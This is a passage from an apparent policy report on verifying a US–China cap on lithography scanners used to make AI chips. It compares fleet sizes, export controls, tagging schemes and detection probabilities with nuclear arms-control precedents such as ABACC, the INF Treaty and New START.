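The failures are consistent with all three conditions, but they cannot show which one matters most, because the pairs that lacked confidence also lacked the willingness to be inspected. Willingness also explains little, because it is nearly the same as accepting inspectors, which is the outcome to be explained.

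The wider record casts more doubt on the need for confidence than on any other condition. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites from 1988 without anything like the relationship between Alfonsín and Sarney, but they did have the years of preparation that Cheon describes and a treaty that named the sites. Their experience and that of the Korean guard posts suggest that a limited, well-defined task may make up for some missing trust, although a search for undeclared plants probably needs more trust.

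The United States and China partly meet the first condition. Engineers in both countries work with the same makes of DUV scanner, so an inspector from either would understand most of what they saw. But the two governments share no register of machines and have not agreed on which ones count. Contact between specialists, which Fernández considered the origin of trust, has also become harder. Since October 2022, American rules have barred US citizens from helping advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. Argentine and Brazilian experts, by contrast, consulted each other even on military matters, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

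The United States and China do not meet the second condition. Argentine military planners had stopped treating Brazil as their most likely enemy years before ABACC, but American and Chinese forces still plan for a possible war over Taiwan.

The third is untested. The United States and China both let international inspectors into chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States accepted Soviet inspectors under the INF Treaty. Neither the United States nor China has offered to let the other's nationals into a fab.

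CEBRI's point about shared interests may be the most serious difficulty for lithography. ABACC let Argentina and Brazil enrich as much uranium for civilian use as they liked, so neither gave up a market by accepting it. A cap on scanners would reduce both countries' sales, and one of them would lose a lead. Each would have to believe that an unrestricted AI race was worse than these losses, and keep believing it when it thought it was winning.

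## What does reciprocity mean when the two fleets are unequal?

A cap on scanners would apply to two very different fleets. ASML counts 314 EUV machines in use worldwide, none of them in China. Chinese fabs rely on several hundred DUV machines, more than half of which they bought after the end of 2023. Washington and Beijing could therefore both ask for a reciprocal agreement but mean different things by it.

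### Where the EUV machines are

A Bloomberg report made ASML's count public in June 2026. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) repeats the figures of 314 machines in use and 26 decommissioned. Few of them are High-NA machines, the newest type. In September, ten of these were running at four customers and three more were on the way, according to TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026).

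There seems to be no public count of EUV machines by country. The best clue is TSMC's statement that it had 56% of the world's installed machines in 2023 (DIGITIMES, 2024). If its share is now between 50% and 60%, TSMC has roughly 155 to 190 of the 314, most of them in Taiwan and some at its plant in Arizona. The other 125 to 160 belong mainly to Samsung and SK Hynix, which make most of their chips in South Korea, and to the American companies Intel and Micron, which also have fabs abroad. The number in the United States is therefore probably in the dozens. The US government could open those machines to inspectors on its own, but it would need other governments' consent for the rest.

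The US government has suggested that ASML's figure of zero for China may be wrong. Bloomberg reported on 18 June 2026 that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's leaders he was concerned that an EUV machine might have ended up in China. ASML told Reuters that it had never shipped one there, nor any component specially designed for one. According to IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026), ASML also said that its most advanced EUV systems weigh 180 tons and are about the size of a school bus.

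The evidence for Lutnick's concern is weak. Every account of it goes back to one news report about private meetings, and TechSpot notes that officials showed no evidence. ASML's denial isn't independent, because the company would be in serious trouble if a machine had gone missing. But inspectors could check ASML's count by visiting the 314 machines and tracing what became of the other 26, which would settle most of the matter.

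### What China has, and what it can make

China's most capable scanners are immersion DUV machines, which put a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. The most detailed estimate of their number comes from the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank that wants to ban their sale to China. In a September 2026 report, summarised in Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* (2026), former US officials Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan estimate that Chinese-owned fabs imported about 343 immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026. About 270 are from the NXT:1980i family, 28 are newer and about 45 are older.

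This count of imports includes any machines that fabs have since retired or sold abroad, and it leaves out foreign-owned fabs in China. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* describes the total as plausible but the yearly figures as less certain. According to CTS, Chinese fabs bought about 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, which would be around 70% of all the immersion scanners ASML sold in those years. ASML's accounts show that China was an exceptionally large customer, but they are not detailed enough to confirm these numbers. Chinese fabs can also buy such machines second-hand.

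A reasonable estimate is 300 to 350 immersion scanners in Chinese-owned fabs, plus an unknown number in foreign-owned ones. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China develops domestic DUV lithography, but likelihood of EUV advance remains wafer-thin* gives a much larger figure of about 1,400 ASML DUV systems in China, which probably includes older DUV machines that do not use immersion. An agreement on "DUV scanners" could therefore cover 300 machines or well over a thousand, depending on how it defines the term.

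Model names would make a poor definition. The two summaries of the CTS report disagree about which newer models China has, and Tom's Hardware points out that ASML never sold an NXT:1980i, only variants such as the 1980Di and 1980Fi. Chinese fabs have also reportedly fitted older ASML scanners with better wafer stages, optics and sensors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, so these scanners can do more than their original model names suggest.

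With these machines, China can make 7-nanometre-class processors, such as Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and some older types of the fast memory that AI chips need, but much of the output is wasted. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports an industry estimate that only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, says the figure may be as low as 20% for SMIC's next process, in the 5-nanometre class.

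Fedasiuk and Torres also give enough detail to estimate how many wafers China's scanners could process. One immersion scanner can make at most about 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. A 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and with DUV the dozen or so finest have to be done two to four times, which makes roughly 90 to 115 passes. If every pass used an immersion scanner, one machine could support

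2,400,000 ÷ 115 ≈ 21,000 to 2,400,000 ÷ 90 ≈ 27,000 wafers a year.

The real figure would be lower because machines stop for maintenance, or higher if older scanners handled the coarser layers.

China makes far fewer AI chips than its scanners could support. CTS estimates that one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips a year in a fab with enough other equipment. At that rate, 270 machines could support 27 million a year. Huawei's reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that it packages into AI chips. Many of the scanners are used for other products, since China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips. Memory and packaging also limit output. A cap at the present number of scanners would therefore still let China make many more AI chips if it overcame these other constraints.

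### Scanners built in China

China's 2015 industrial plan called for domestic immersion scanners before 2025 and domestic EUV machines before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. China appears to have missed the first target by a year or more. SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion scanner since September 2025. In July 2026 The Information, citing anonymous sources, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion scanners and would make about five that year and 20 in 2027.

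Five machines would be less than 4% of the roughly 130 immersion systems that ASML ships in a typical year. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has published the Chinese machine's speed or how accurately it lines up one layer with the next. Both matter a great deal when a chip needs repeated exposures. In CNA's *China's home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, William Beavington of Jefferies said that earlier reports of such progress had proved false, and Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said that delivering a machine is much easier than keeping it running all day for a year. The machines reportedly use some Japanese parts.

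China's EUV effort is at an earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese scientists, helped by former ASML engineers, had built a prototype. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) expects commercial use in 2030 at the earliest and warns that Beijing has overstated such breakthroughs before. War on the Rocks points out that even with a working copy, China would still need the suppliers and maintenance skills to run EUV machines at a competitive scale.

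The few scanners built in China matter more to inspectors than to chip production. ASML knows where it delivered each of its scanners, so its records could be the starting point for a register. There would be no such outside record for a scanner that a Chinese company built and sold to a Chinese fab. The longer an agreement takes, the more of China's fleet is likely to consist of these scanners.

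### Are the two sides really equals?

The gap is much smaller in AI models, where most estimates put the best Chinese models months behind the best American ones. By contrast, China's most advanced home-made DUV scanner is comparable to a machine ASML designed in 2008, according to Tom's Hardware. CNAS calls the shortage of computing power China's main bottleneck in training and using AI at scale, and Fedasiuk and Torres put the country's output at only 1–2% of the US-led chip industry's capacity.

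The United States and China are therefore close to equal as AI developers and have equal rank under the NPT, but their scanner fleets are unequal. This makes an agreement harder to reach. Washington has a reason to want limits on China's chipmaking because the two countries' models are close, but it may think the gap in scanners lets it impose those limits without giving anything in return.

The comparison also depends on which machines count as American. If the US side includes Taiwan, South Korea and other partners, it has every commercial EUV scanner and most immersion DUV scanners. If it includes only machines on American soil, it has dozens of EUV scanners, and China may have more immersion DUV scanners than it does.

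### Denial or a permitted fleet

American policy is to deny China the machines rather than negotiate how many it may have. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has blocked EUV sales to China since 2019. In September 2023 it began requiring export licences for the better immersion scanners, and a US rule later that year barred the NXT:1980Di from a handful of advanced Chinese fabs, as South China Morning Post's *China's imports of Dutch chip-making equipment surged tenfold in November* reported. The Dutch began requiring licences for that model too in September 2024 but still approve some sales.

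The House Select Committee on the CCP complains in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that these rules stop particular companies in China from buying advanced DUV machines but let others buy them. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points to a second gap. American toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and its Japanese counterparts may. Washington has not substantially updated its own controls since December 2024.

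The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would close both gaps. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, it would ban sales of immersion DUV scanners to anyone in China. It would also restrict servicing, spare parts and technical support for SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese companies. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules, after which Washington could extend its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. By December 2026 the deadline for allies had lengthened to eight months, according to Hindustan Times, and Congress was about to decide whether to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes.

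A verified limit would require Washington to accept that China may keep a certain number of scanners, and probably that ASML may go on maintaining them, because a permitted fleet that nobody may repair would soon shrink. According to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act would stop future administrations from loosening the export controls by themselves, so if it passed, Congress would have to change the law before a president could offer these terms.

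How much Washington would give up depends on whether denial works. Export controls cannot take back the immersion scanners China already has, so denial would have to work by letting them wear out. CNAS argues that ASML's machines need servicing by the company's engineers about every six months and that the fleet would degrade significantly within a year without it. If so, letting China keep a maintained fleet would be a large concession.

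There are good reasons to doubt that the fleet would degrade so quickly. The six-month figure comes from a single expert, and Chinese fabs have reportedly used independent engineers to upgrade their machines, which is harder than routine maintenance. Triolo thinks that withdrawing ASML's engineers would give China's own scanner industry a "huge shot in the arm". A lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times expects that a Chinese toolmaker would hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. CNAS replies that China has been pursuing self-sufficiency for over a decade anyway, and has too few lithography engineers to both repair old machines and design new ones.

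Denial probably slows China down, but by an uncertain amount and at a growing cost to allies. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It has also issued decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with other countries' sanctions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). As Chinese scanners improve, Washington will have less to lose from a negotiated limit but also less to offer China.

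### Five things that could be equal

A reciprocal agreement could give both countries the same rules, the same number of visits, equally intrusive visits, the same chance of being caught cheating, or the same sacrifice. When the fleets are unequal, making one of these equal usually makes another unequal.

Identical rules are the easiest to write. But if both sides made the same promise to add no more EUV scanners, the United States and its partners would keep 314 machines and China would have none. The INF Treaty also had one rule for both sides, and it required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Moscow accepted this because the rule removed American missiles that it particularly feared, whereas a freeze on EUV scanners would remove nothing that Beijing fears.

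ABACC's inspection effort differs between Argentina and Brazil because it reflects how much there is to inspect in each country. Equal numbers of visits to the United States and China would ignore that difference. If an agreement covered only EUV, China would have no commercial machines to declare, so inspectors there could only look for undeclared ones. Adding immersion DUV would give inspectors many sites to visit in China, quite possibly more than in the United States.

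Equal intrusiveness would mean that inspectors could enter the same kinds of room, ask the same questions and take the same measurements in both countries. The same visit could still carry different risks for the two sides. Companies running American fabs would worry mainly about their manufacturing secrets, while those running Chinese fabs would also worry that inspectors might see which restricted machines and parts they had obtained, and from whom, when the United States was still enforcing sanctions.

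Equal sacrifice is the hardest to define because the two sides would give up different things. If each gave up a tenth of its main fleet, the US side would lose 31 EUV scanners and China would lose 34 immersion DUV scanners, but the US side would lose far more capacity to make advanced chips. China could answer that it was giving up a tenth of a much smaller capacity, and with it some of its chance to catch up. ASML would also bear much of the cost.

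### The chance of detection

The chance of being caught can be calculated. Suppose a country lists N sites, and d of them have something that does not match the declaration, such as an extra scanner. Inspectors visit n different sites, chosen at random. They could choose n sites from N in C(N, n) different ways, and C(N − d, n) of those choices would miss every bad site. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

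1 − C(N − d, n) ÷ C(N, n).

With only one bad site, this simplifies to n ÷ N. The table applies the formula to two invented countries, one with 10 sites and one with 40.

| Sites | Bad sites | Visits | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 50% |
| 40 | 1 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 40 | 1 | 20 | 50% |
| 40 | 4 | 5 | 43% |

If one country has four times as many sites as the other, and each has one bad site and receives five visits, inspectors are four times as likely to catch the smaller country's. To make the odds equal, the larger country would have to receive 20 visits, with four times the disruption and four times the exposure of its secrets.

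The last row of the table shows that the result depends on what counts as the same violation. If a tenth of the sites in each country are in violation, five visits to each country give fairly similar odds of detection, 50% and 43%. Equal visits would therefore be reasonable if the worry was cheating in proportion to fleet size, but a poor choice if a fixed number of hidden scanners, say 20, would be equally dangerous in either country.

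Time also helps the inspectors. If they made five new random visits each year and the one bad site in the larger country stayed bad, their chance of finding it would reach about 49% after five years:

1 − 0.875⁵ ≈ 0.49.

But the hidden scanner could have been printing chips for most of that time.

All these figures assume that inspectors choose sites at random, that the host cannot move a machine before they arrive, and that they always notice a discrepancy. If they noticed it only 80% of the time, the odds with one bad site and five visits would fall to 40% and 10%. The formula also treats every site as equally suspicious, whereas real inspectors would go more often to large fabs or to places that intelligence had flagged. Most importantly, it assumes that the bad site is on the list. Lutnick was worried about scanners in unlisted buildings, which random visits to listed fabs would never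 find.

### What each government would probably want

The two governments have not negotiated over any of this, so their preferences can only be inferred from their interests. On the limits themselves, Washington would probably want identical rules that start from the existing fleets, because these would preserve its side's lead. Beijing would probably argue for equal sacrifice, or for equal ceilings high enough to let it catch up. Brazil's nuclear establishment resisted controls as long as Argentina was ahead in enrichment, and China has a similar reason to resist a freeze before it has EUV machines of its own.

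If the agreement covered DUV machines, Washington would probably want inspections to have an equal chance of detecting violations in each country. That would mean more visits to China if it had more sites. American officials could also argue that inspectors need fewer visits in the United States because chip companies there announce new fabs and report to shareholders. Beijing would probably prefer equal numbers of equally intrusive visits. It could then tell its public that China was not under foreign supervision, and it would face a lower chance of detection if it had more sites.

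These preferences could reverse if the agreement covered only EUV. All the declared machines would then be on the American side, so Beijing would have good reason to want visits in proportion to the number of machines. Washington would want at least as many visits in China as in the United States, to look for undeclared machines.

One possible bargain would set the number of visits by a formula based on sites and machines, as ABACC in effect does with nuclear plants. China would host more visits, and in return it would be allowed a permitted fleet with guaranteed maintenance, which it cannot be sure of today. The United States could then inspect fabs that it now has to monitor from a distance. American critics would object that the maintenance would help China make AI chips immediately, while the inspections would take years to show whether China was keeping to the limit.

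## How does verifying a cap differ from verifying a ban?

Suppose an inspector found six lithography scanners in a Shanghai fab. If the US–China agreement banned scanners, any one of the six would prove a breach. Under a cap of 100, all six might be lawful, and the inspector would have to know how many scanners China had everywhere else at the same time to tell whether it was complying.

Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, use missiles to show why a cap is hard to verify. Inspectors might find thirty at one site in January, forty at a second in June and fifty at a third in December. The total could be 120, but missiles moved between visits may have been counted twice or missed. Visiting every site at once would solve this, but it would take many inspectors and be extremely intrusive. Declaring how many missiles each site holds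 would help, although inspectors still could not be sure they had seen everything at a site.

Scanners are easier to count because they rarely move. A fab could not secretly remove a 180-ton machine the night before an inspection. Inspectors would therefore worry less about counting a machine twice than about unlisted machines.

A ban also makes cheating harder to hide. If a state has no lawful scanners, it has no legitimate reason to train operators, buy lenses or order light-sensitive film. Under a cap, it does all of these things openly and could divert some of the people and supplies to a hidden machine.

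### Turning a limit into a ban

Fetter and Garwin propose making exactly as many tags as the treaty allows weapons and attaching one to each permitted weapon. The limit then works like a ban on untagged weapons. An untagged weapon found anywhere is evidence of a breach, even if inspectors don't know where all the others are.

Tagging works only if nobody can copy a tag or move it to another weapon without leaving a trace. One method is to blow glitter into a patch of epoxy resin on the weapon and record the pattern, which is practically impossible to reproduce. An electronic tag could instead store a series of secret numbers. At each reading it would give out one number and then erase it, and inspectors would compare that number with a master list. Anyone who listened in would learn only a number that no longer worked.

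It also matters which part carries the tag. A tag on a tank's fender would be useless, because the owner could bolt the same fender onto one tank after another. Fetter and Garwin suggest the turret, which is valuable and hard to remove. A scanner has no obvious equivalent. Fabs can replace its wafer stage, optics and sensors, so a tag on one of those parts might end up on a different machine. A tag on the frame would stay with the machine but would not show that it had become more capable. An agreement might therefore need tags on several parts.

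Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Fetter and Garwin think a few percent of a weapon's price might be acceptable for a tag, and even 1% of a $400 million scanner is $4 million. Chipmakers would be more likely to object to a foreign device on a machine that has to position wafers to within a few nanometres. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, met a similar objection to putting tags on nuclear warheads, so in the early 1990s they proposed the "Buddy Tag", which *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* revisits. The tag sits near the weapon instead of on it. At a short-notice inspection, the host has to produce one tag for each weapon, and a motion sensor in each tag shows whether someone has just brought it in from another site. In a fab, the tags could hang on a wall outside the room with the scanners.

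Tagging a few hundred scanners would be a small job compared with earlier proposals. *Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990) proposed tagging for a treaty that might limit more than 140,000 conventional weapons in 21 European and North American countries. The governments settled for data exchanges and inspections, and no major arms treaty appears to have adopted the full tagging scheme.

### Machines that never had a tag

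Tags cannot reveal an undeclared scanner. A government could show inspectors 100 tagged machines and run 20 more in an unlisted building. But it could not bring the hidden machines into a declared fab or send them to a monitored workshop for repair. Fetter and Garwin argue that a cheater would have to build a separate, secret system for production, testing, maintenance and training. This would be expensive, and more people would know about the violation and might reveal it.

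A secret system of this kind would be hard to sustain for ASML's machines, which need specialised parts and service, but easier for scanners that a Chinese company built and maintained. Secret chipmaking may still be easier to find than a secret stock of tanks. Tanks can be stored until a war starts, but a scanner is useful only when it is running, which requires power, chemicals, a clean room and dozens of other machines.

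Tags are most useful against cheating on a large scale. In one of Fetter and Garwin's examples, a state hides 100 untagged missiles among lawful ones in a large deployment area. Each inspection covers 1% of the area and has a 20% chance of finding any particular missile there. With four inspections a year, the chance of finding at least one untagged missile within two years is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.2)^(100 × 8) ≈ 80%.

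The chance of detecting a violation depends heavily on the number of unlawful missiles, but not on the number of lawful ones, because each lawful missile has a tag. With 20 hidden missiles instead of 100, the same inspections would have only a 27% chance of detecting a violation.

Even if an untagged item would prove a violation, inspectors might never get to see one. Fetter and Garwin point out that a government with an untagged weapon at a site would find an excuse to delay or refuse the inspection. If other countries had come to regard a missing tag as the only real evidence of cheating, they might not react to a refused inspection. A scanner agreement should therefore state in advance how the two sides will treat a refusal.

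Tags also cannot make up for a vague definition of what is limited. If inspectors enforcing a limit on troops met an armed man in uniform without a tag, the host could say he was a policeman. A fab could similarly describe an untagged scanner as a research instrument, or as an older model that the agreement did not cover.

### What 20 hidden scanners are worth

A cap can tolerate verification errors that would defeat a ban. If each side is allowed 100 scanners and one hides 20 more, it has 120 to its rival's 100. Under a ban, the same 20 scanners would give the cheater a capability its rival lacks entirely. Fetter and Garwin report general agreement that a hidden stock of weapons matters militarily only if it is a sizeable fraction of the permitted stock.

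For AI chips, though, a fifth more scanners could mean much more than a fifth more output, because most scanners print other things. If only 25 of the 100 lawful machines made AI chips, 20 equally productive hidden machines that made nothing else would raise AI chip output by about 80%. How a country's fleet compares with its rival's also matters less if a certain amount of computing power is dangerous no matter how much the other side has.

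The other weakness of a cap is that a state could leave the agreement and expand quickly, because it would still have trained staff, suppliers and working fabs. A state that had honestly given up its scanners would first have to rebuild an industry. Arms controllers call this rapid expansion breakout, and American and Russian warheads show how it might happen. New START, the treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026, capped the warheads ready for use but let each side keep others in reserve. When it expired, Thomas DiNanno, the American under-secretary of state for arms control, pointed out that the United States still had this reserve and could use it. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators that Russia might load its spare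 warheads faster.

Breakout with scanners would normally be slower, because someone has to build the machines first. If China's domestic producer really makes 20 immersion scanners in 2027, it would need about a year to add 20% to a fleet of 100. Spare machines would shorten the delay, so a cap would have to include them. New START similarly limited deployed missiles and bombers to 700, and launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not, to 800.

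### Exempt fabs

Euratom sets no limit on military material, but a cap on scanners limits a country's total, civilian and military. If inspectors count 100 machines in civilian fabs and may not ask about military ones, they know only that the country has at least 100.

An exemption for military fabs would also undo much of the benefit of tagging, because an inspector who found an untagged scanner on a lorry could not call it a breach if the host said it was going to one of those fabs.

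The two sides could avoid both problems by tagging the military machines and counting them towards the cap, while keeping inspectors out of the rooms where the machines operated. Inspectors would read each machine's tag at the gate when it went in, and again if it came out. Brazil's submarine fuel would come under a similar rule. The main gap would be that a military fab could assemble machines on site from parts. Scanners travel in many separate crates, so whoever watched the gate would have to recognise the important components.

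Exemptions caused trouble under New START as well. The United States altered some B-52 bombers and submarine launch tubes so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons, and stopped counting them toward the treaty's limits. Russia was not convinced that the changes were permanent. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, American officials answered that they had already exhibited the converted items and that Russia could examine them. The United States also complained that Russia was misusing a clause that let a country exempt facilities from inspection.

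### Why ABACC is only a partial precedent

ABACC has never had to check a cap, because Argentina and Brazil gave up nuclear explosives but set no limit on peaceful enrichment. If Brazil opens and declares another centrifuge hall, ABACC has to inspect it, but the added capacity breaks no rule. Inspectors look for material that has left its declared use, which might be a sign that either country is breaking its promise about explosives.

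ABACC shows that two former rivals can keep agreed national accounts, which a cap would also require. But nobody compares ABACC's totals with a limit, so a country that declares more uranium faces little more than extra inspections. Under a cap, declaring one more scanner could put a country in breach, so it would have a stronger incentive to leave a machine off the list than countries normally have to hide uranium from ABACC.

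The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came closer to a cap on machines. It let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz, and the IAEA monitored the surplus machines in storage. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its enrichment limits the following year. Because only Iran accepted these limits, agreements between the United States and Russia are better precedents for limits between equals.

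### The INF Treaty, a ban between equals

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two governments first exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and sites. Inspectors checked the lists and watched the missiles' destruction. Each side could also make up to 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, while the destruction was under way, then 15 a year for the next five years and 10 a year for the last five.

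Even a ban can require continuous inspection if a permitted item resembles the banned one. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 missile and was still making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile, parts of which looked much like the SS-20. Visits alone would not have been enough, so American inspectors lived beside the factory gate and examined what came out, an arrangement called portal monitoring. EUV and DUV scanners are easy to tell apart, but a ban on immersion scanners that allowed other DUV machines would be closer to the Votkinsk problem.

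Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban continued. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia eventually displayed the missile's launch canister and said the missile's range was just under the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. Both governments agreed that the missile existed, so finding one could not settle whether Russia had broken the treaty. A single forbidden item proves a breach only if both sides accept that it is forbidden, and the United States and China might disagree in the same way about an upgraded scanner.

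The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched version of a cruise missile that the treaty had always allowed at sea. A ban does not prevent breakout if a closely related technology remains legal.

### New START, a cap between equals

New START, which came into force on 5 February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, in addition to the limits of 700 and 800 on missiles, launchers and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) explains that the two countries got most of their information from satellites and other national means. Bilateral treaties have often protected this kind of surveillance. In Andersson Sundén and colleagues' dataset, all ten clauses against interfering with it and all seven against concealment are in bilateral agreements.

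Satellites can see a missile silo but not the number of warheads on the missile inside. New START therefore added several further checks.

Twice a year, each side declared its total number of warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base. Between declarations, each notified the other when a missile moved or entered or left service. Every missile and heavy bomber also had its own identification number. The owner applied the numbers, so they were more like a car's registration plate than Fetter and Garwin's tags, but inspectors could check them against the declared lists.

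Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make 18 inspections a year. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides them into ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites that had only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads were on each missile. The inspectors then chose one missile and checked the number on it.

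Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks would have roughly a 65% chance of catching at least one. If only one in a hundred did, the chance would be about 10%. But the hosts had to declare a warhead count for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would choose, which made lying risky. An inspector at a fab could likewise ask for a list of all the scanners and their capabilities, then choose one to examine.

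The total under a cap depends on the counting rules. Under the earlier START I treaty's rules, the United States was counted as having more than 5,900 deployed warheads in July 2009, while the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. New START counted the warheads actually on missiles, but it counted each bomber as one warhead even though a bomber can carry several. Negotiators of a scanner cap would face a similar choice. Counting every machine as one is easy to check but treats an old DUV scanner like a new EUV one. A formula based on output would be fairer but would need regular revision.

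New START also left out some weapons, including Russia's large stock of short-range nuclear weapons and some new designs, such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile. DiNanno called the imbalance in short-range weapons an "intolerable disadvantage". An agreement that capped only EUV scanners would invite the same complaint about DUV scanners.

### What happened when the inspections stopped

By February 2023, the United States and Russia had made 328 inspections under New START and exchanged 25,449 notifications. All the inspections took place before March 2020, when both governments halted them because of Covid-19, and they never resumed. The treaty allowed each country 18 inspections a year, or 324 between them in the nine years to February 2020, so both had used nearly every visit they were allowed.

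President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine and British and French nuclear weapons. Russia said it would stay within the treaty's limits, but it stopped sending data and notifications. The United States then withheld its own.

American assessments of Russia's compliance with New START became less certain as inspections and then data exchanges stopped. At the end of 2022, after almost three years without inspections but with data still arriving, the United States thought Russia was probably under the 1,550-warhead limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. Two years later, with no data either, it could not say whether Russia was. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department was highly confident that Russia had not engaged in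 large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have gone slightly over at times. The department acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all the doubt.

A cap is hard to verify when a country is close to the limit, as Russia was. If American analysts could estimate a scanner fleet to within five machines, they could clear a country that had 80 under a cap of 100, but not one that had 98. Most countries would want to use their full allowance, so they would usually be in the range where the uncertainty matters most. One remedy is to agree on a small margin above the cap within which an apparent excess leads to questions before accusations.

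In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump said he wanted a new and better one. Six days later Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Neither country can now use inspections or exchanged data to verify that the other is complying.

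Talks have gone slowly. The Kremlin said on 6 February that Russia and the United States both wanted negotiations soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). American and Russian officials met in Geneva on 23 February, and Fakti.bg (2026), relaying Reuters, reported that the Americans planned a similar meeting with the Chinese the next day. Yet in August a source told Kommersant (2026) that Washington and Moscow were not holding talks on the subject. In October Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping at the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in China, according to An Ninh Thủ Đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026). On 16 November the American ambassador to NATO was still calling a treaty among all the nuclear powers a possibility, RIA Novosti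 (2026) reported.

China is the main obstacle to the treaty Washington says it wants. Its arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, and the Pentagon thinks it may pass 1,000 by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Beijing refuses to join talks on limits at this stage and says the two largest nuclear powers should cut first. It would probably resist a freeze on scanners in the same way.

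### How much uncertainty is tolerable?

No number of inspections can make it certain that a country is complying with a cap, so governments have to decide how much doubt they will accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this choice in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the doubtful sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, but the United States wanted seven.

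Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that both numbers were political judgements, rather than scientific findings, about how much risk of undetected tests and of spying by inspectors a government would tolerate. Science had some influence, because Washington had earlier asked for as many as 20 visits and lowered its demand partly because seismology had improved. But no measurement could show that seven visits were enough and three were not.

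The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, and they never resolved this. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor without visiting each other's territory. It did not ban underground tests, and the two countries later carried out more than 1,000 of them.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification to describe how opponents of a full ban used the remaining doubt. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but the size and difficulty of the job depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and the consequences of getting caught.

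A cap on scanners would invite the same argument. Daley asks how large a violation of limits on training AI models inspectors must be able to find, with what probability, and how soon. The same questions apply to scanners. An American senator could argue that China might have a secret fab full of Chinese-made scanners, and no number of visits to listed fabs would disprove this. The two governments could give inspectors a more realistic task by agreeing beforehand on the smallest hidden fleet that would worry them. If 20 extra scanners would matter and three would not, inspectors could plan their work around finding 20. But the governments might disagree on the number, and whichever feared the other's progress more would probably want a lower one.

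## What could a rival's inspectors learn inside a chip plant?

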